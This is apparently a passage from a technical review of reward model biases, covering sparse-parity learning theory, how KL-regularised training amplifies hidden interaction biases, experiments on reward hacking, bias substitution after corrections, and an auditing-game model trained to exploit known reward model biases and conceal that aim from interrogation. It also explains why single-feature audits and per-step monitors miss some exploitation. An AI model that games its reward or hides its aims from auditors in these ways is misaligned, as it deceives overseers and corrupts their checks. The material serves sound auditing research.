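The standard test is the sparse parity problem described earlier, with $k$ relevant features among $d$. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on products of two, three or four features hidden among 10 to 30. All of them could learn the products, though transformers, the type of network behind language models, needed larger batches of examples. The number of training steps needed grew roughly as $d$ to a power proportional to $k$. The error usually stayed near 50% for most of the training, then suddenly fell to zero. Barak and colleagues show that the networks were strengthening the right features all along, with no visible effect on the error. If reward models behave similarly, auditing an early version would reveal little about a version trained for longer.

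Not every product is equally slow to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the difficulty by a function's "leap". Put the function's terms in the order that adds new features as gradually as possible. The leap is the largest number of new features that any term adds. They conjecture that a function with leap $L$ takes about $d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, with a new example at each step. Their rule gives these results for some of the rewards discussed earlier:

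| Reward | Leap | Steps needed | With ten times as many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4a$ | 1 | $d$ | 10 times the steps |
| $0.4ab$ | 2 | $d$ | 10 times |
| $0.3a+0.4abc$ | 2 | $d$ | 10 times |
| $0.3a+0.4ab+0.4abc$ | 1 | $d$ | 10 times |
| $0.4abc$ | 3 | $d^2$ | 100 times |

A pure pair is therefore about as easy to learn as a single feature, and the long delays begin with strict interactions of three features. An interaction of three features is easier to learn when the reward also includes effects of fewer features. With $0.3a+0.4abc$, once the network has learned $a$, its weights already respond to that feature, and it has to find only $b$ and $c$. If a developer curates the preference data until $a$ has no average effect, only $0.4abc$ remains, and this bias is harder both for the network to learn and for the auditor to find.

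Abbe and colleagues proved a version of their rule only for a class of functions, with normally distributed inputs, two-layer networks and a modified training procedure. *The staircase property* (2021) proves that one training algorithm learns functions with a complete staircase in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and simpler networks on noisy parities of half the input features. The transformers were more robust to wrong labels but had difficulty learning large parities, even when these predicted the label very well. With a fixed number of training steps, giving the transformers more distinct examples could slow learning so much that their final accuracy fell, whereas the simpler networks improved steadily with more data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width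 setting and used different training settings, so these differences may not be due to architecture alone.

Transformers trained on ordinary text also start with simple patterns. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, made copies of a text dataset that preserve interactions among words only up to a chosen order. Their transformers stopped improving on the low-order interactions while still learning the higher-order ones. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) describes a similar sequence, and adds that high-order interactions carry over less well to new examples. However, *Position* (2026), which calls for more study of how networks change during training, suggests that networks may learn simple patterns first only because those patterns are frequent.

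### What pretraining changes

Most of these experiments start from random weights, but a reward model starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. If its internal state already represents "a confident claim with a source", the last layer needs only one new weight to reward it, and the bias is as easy to learn as any single feature. For learning, a bias's order is the number of the *network's* features it combines, which cannot be determined from an auditor's list. Pretrained models surely represent many combinations that people find meaningful, such as agreement with the user, but it is less clear whether they represent arbitrary ones.

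Real reward models learn some near-pure interactions. In the clearest example so far, triple spaces raise Skywork-V2-8B's scores on some topics and lower them on others. But a reward model can also learn a simpler rule from data that contains an interaction.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) provide an example in *Alignment Tampering*, although they were studying a different problem. They trained a language model to mention "AI" in about half of its answers to prompts containing "can you", and to make those answers better than the rest. They then sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and trained a reward model on the best and worst answer to each prompt. In 41% of these pairs, only the best answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the worst one did. The word itself did not earn the higher rankings, since GPT-4.1 ranked the version without "AI" higher 79%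 of the time when the content was otherwise similar.

The reward model learned to favour the word "AI". On 1,000 new prompts, it scored the version with the word higher in 77% of pairs with similar content. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%. So did direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

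A rate of 100% means that the bias had spread to prompts without the trigger phrase. Before this training, the language model mentioned "AI" in 42% of answers to prompts with the phrase, 12% of answers to prompts without it, and 19% of answers overall, which implies that only about a quarter of the test prompts contained the phrase. The reward model favoured "AI" in 77% of pairs, which also suggests a bias beyond prompts with the phrase. If the phrase was equally common in those 1,000 prompts, and the reward model had favoured "AI" in only half of the pairs without it, the overall rate could have been at most about 63%.

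An audit of single features would find the resulting bias easily. The simple rule caused the reward model few errors here, because the planted pattern did not train it to penalise "AI" on other prompts. With a pure interaction, however, any rule about one feature alone is wrong as often as it is right.

Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which is to plant a pure interaction in preference labels, train reward models on datasets of different sizes, and measure the four-version contrast in each model. The test would take little compute and would show how far the theory about random features applies to pretrained models.

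### What an optimised policy does with the $0.4ab$ reward

Now suppose that the reward model has the bias. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The best possible policy, meaning the language model in training, has a simple formula, which Lamparth and colleagues use in their analysis:

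$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. The formula multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the original model writes all four kinds of answer equally often and $\beta$ is 0.2, training changes their shares as follows:

| Kind of answer | Before | Reward | Multiplier | After |
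|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, citation | 25% | +0.4 | $e^{2}\approx7.39$ | 49.1% |
| Confident, no citation | 25% | −0.4 | $e^{-2}\approx0.14$ | 0.9% |
| Hesitant, citation | 25% | −0.4 | 0.14 | 0.9% |
| Hesitant, no citation | 25% | +0.4 | 7.39 | 49.1% |

Half of the answers are still confident, and half still have citations. But the average of $ab$ has risen from 0 to

$$\frac{e^{2}-e^{-2}}{e^{2}+e^{-2}}=\tanh(2)\approx0.96.$$

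A developer who tracks tone and citations separately will see no change in either, even though the correlation between them rises from 0 to 0.96.

For a bias of $\gamma ab$, the correlation after training is $\tanh(\gamma/\beta)$, so a weak penalty magnifies a small bias. This makes some biases easier to find after training than before it. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 answers from the model before training and 1,000 after, and compares all 4,950 correlations among 100 balanced features. With a Bonferroni correction, there is an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.24. When $\beta$ is 0.2, a bias of only 0.05 is enough to produce that change, whereas finding the same bias in human labels takes about 22,000 preference pairs. (A new correlation isn't necessarily a bias, since good training changes writing in many ways. A four-version contrast can check whether the reward model caused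 it.)

Correlations between pairs of features can also miss a bias. With a $0.4abc$ reward, the average of each feature and of the product of each pair stays at zero, while the average of $abc$ rises to 0.96. To detect interactions between a prompt and an answer, the developer should track each type of prompt separately. With a $0.4ua$ reward, where $u$ marks technical prompts and $a$ marks jargon, the optimised policy uses jargon in 98% of answers to technical prompts and 2% of answers to casual ones. If the two types of prompt are equally common, its overall use of jargon doesn't change.

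The averages stay flat only when the features start balanced. If 80% of the original answers had citations, training would raise the share of confident answers from 50% to 79%, and the developer would notice a drift in tone.

A real training run may not reach the optimum either. If a policy has to choose tone and citations independently and starts with an even balance of each, changing either one alone doesn't affect the average reward. A small random shift then grows until the policy writes almost only confident answers with citations, or almost only hesitant answers without them. Tracking each feature separately would catch this within one run, but an average over runs could hide it, because runs that drift in opposite directions cancel out. A language model writes one word at a time, so its choice about citations can depend on the tone it has already set. Adding a citation to an answer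 that began confidently raises the reward, so the model can learn to match the citation to the tone.

### When a policy discovers a bias

The formula also doesn't account for whether training ever samples the rewarded feature. In answers about politics, triple spaces raised Skywork-V2-8B's score by about 1.39 points. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, the optimum multiplies the odds of triple spaces by about 1,000. If the original model used them in one answer in 10,000, the optimised policy would use them in about 9%. But a training run that samples 2,400 answers at the original rate has a 79% chance of never producing triple spaces, and reinforcement learning can't directly reward something that the policy never produces.

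Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long a model in training takes to discover a bias planted in its reward. A language model judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a planted feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise, or a specific format. They trained the small language model Qwen3-4B on the combined score, with one planted bias per run, using one dataset of instruction-following tasks and one of health questions. They counted exploitation as beginning at the first training step where both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds.

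For each bias, the researchers also computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that did the real task well.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step where exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
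| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature tended to accompany real success. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, so the policy produces it more often and collects the bonus more often. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as how common each feature was at the start. The policy never began exploiting the bias in two further settings (blessings in the instruction tasks and the format in the health questions), possibly because the features were too rare.

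The bias could do large damage once a policy learned to exploit it. Training without a planted bias raised the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

None of these runs planted a bonus that depends on a combination of features, but the results suggest that a bonus for two uncommon features together should take a long time to discover, because the policy will rarely produce both. A pure interaction between two common features, where an answer earns the bonus for having both or neither, should not take long to discover, since half of the answers earn the bonus from the first step. The setup could test this with a small change to the second judge, so that it gives the bonus on that rule.

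The team also built an agent to find the start of exploitation from training logs, without telling it which bias they had planted. The agent compares answers from early and late in training, forms a hypothesis and tests it on more answers. The better of its two versions was off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged each step in isolation, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Comparing answers over time should matter even more for an interaction like $0.4ab$, because no single answer would look odd, whether it is confident with a citation or hesitant without one.

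### Removing one bias and tracking the others

Developers who find a bias usually try to remove it, and the policy may respond by exploiting something else. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They measure a reward model's dependence on a list of features $\Phi=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K)$ by its *linear reliance*,

$$g=\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r],$$

which contains the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the score on the audit distribution. The simplest correction for feature $i$ subtracts $g_i\phi_i$ from the score. Its reliance on that feature is then exactly zero on the audit distribution, so a repeat of the same audit is bound to report success.

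They prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reveal what the correction will do in training, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the reward is the sum of two irrelevant features and quality. Call the irrelevant features length and confidence, and let the developer remove length. The outcome depends on how the features are correlated in the original language model's answers, which the audit answers needn't reflect. With $\beta=1$, four language models with the same reward model and the same audit give:

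| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

If the audit uses answers from the original language model, the auditor can avoid this problem by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the optimised policy's averages without training it. In the $0.4ab$ example, the weighted correlation between tone and citations would be 0.96. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy mostly gives answers that the original model rarely writes.

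Lamparth and colleagues also demonstrated substitution in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model with the triple-space bias, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. They did four runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
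| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence in trivia answers | 80% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and more often wrong on trivia. Without the penalty, these measures stayed close to those of the original model, so the penalty caused the change. Final accuracy was 41%, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52%, so the size of the drop is uncertain. To explain the change, the researchers argue that shorter answers hedge less and that reward models prefer unhedged answers, but they did not test whether the policy was exploiting this preference.

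In this run, pressure moved from one feature to another, not onto a combination. Still, average confidence rose by only four points, while the relation between confidence and correctness weakened by seven. A developer who tracked only average confidence would have missed part of the damage. Pooling the two kinds of question would also have made the loss of accuracy look smaller, because accuracy fell only on open-ended questions.

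A second experiment shows how a correction can remove an average effect and leave opposite effects in its place. The team applied a published method that estimates a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. On general instructions, this reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score, pooled over all prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04 in five reward models. But best-of-N sampling compares answers to the *same* prompt, and there the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For one of the Skywork models, the corrected scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of −0.14 on general instructions and +0.13 on mathematics problems. The researchers fitted the correction separately for the two sets of prompts. A developer who did the same would end up with a reward that penalises length in one setting and favours it in the other. (The method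 of Fein and colleagues, which removes a direction from the reward model's internal state, brought the within-prompt correlation on general instructions closer to zero in all five models.)

Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to run best-of-N sampling or a short training run after each correction, using at least two different starting models. They also recommend reporting changes in correctness and, at a minimum, in average length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed had enough evidence of this kind to show that it worked. These checks would detect the overconfidence in their own run, and any interaction between features that shifts the average of a reported feature.

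It would miss the balanced $0.4ab$ bias completely. The linear reliance on tone and citations is zero on both the audit distribution and the optimised policy's answers, and the averages of tone and citations don't change during training. If a length correction improved quality but pushed the policy towards matching tone with citations, the procedure would record a success with no side effects. The researchers acknowledge that their method can miss changes that don't affect the averages, but consider this a minor problem for length, confidence and sycophancy.

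The framework allows this remedy because its definition of a feature includes products. Adding $ab$ to the list gives a linear reliance of 0.4 and a change in average of 0.96. Tracking every pair this way requires no extra answers.

### Biases that a model has read about

A policy can learn to exploit a bias without discovering it by trial and error. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit reward model biases and hide that it was doing so, then had four teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from the open model Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

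The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 reward model biases. Many of the biases apply only to certain kinds of prompts, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, or for giving a country's population in brackets when the country comes up. The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt and counted how many of the applicable biases each answer exploited. They paired the highest-count answers with the lowest-count ones and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. They held out five biases by removing every example in which one of the five applied.

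DPO made the model exploit the held-out biases more often too, although it had never been rewarded for them and had seen them only in the documents. Ordinary fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers did not produce this generalization. The model had apparently learned a general aim of doing what reward models score highly, and it applied that aim to each kind of prompt as the documents described.

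A policy might take very long to find a bonus for chocolate in recipes by chance, but it can use the bonus immediately if it has read about it, so a bias's rarity no longer protects against exploitation. Overall averages would barely show the result. If 1% of prompts ask for recipes, adding chocolate to every recipe changes at most 1% of answers. However, the experiment doesn't show that models learn such biases from a real reward model, because its reward was a count of known biases.

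Questioning the model stopped working after the team trained it to conceal its aim, and an automated interrogator got almost no confessions even when given information about the biases. Examining the model's internals was more promising. One feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama model became active when the new model mentioned populations, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. These behaviours have little obvious in common, so an auditor working from a list of text features would have no reason to group them. The feature also responds to chemistry and other technical content, and the team doesn't know whether auditors would have recognised its significance without being told what to look for.
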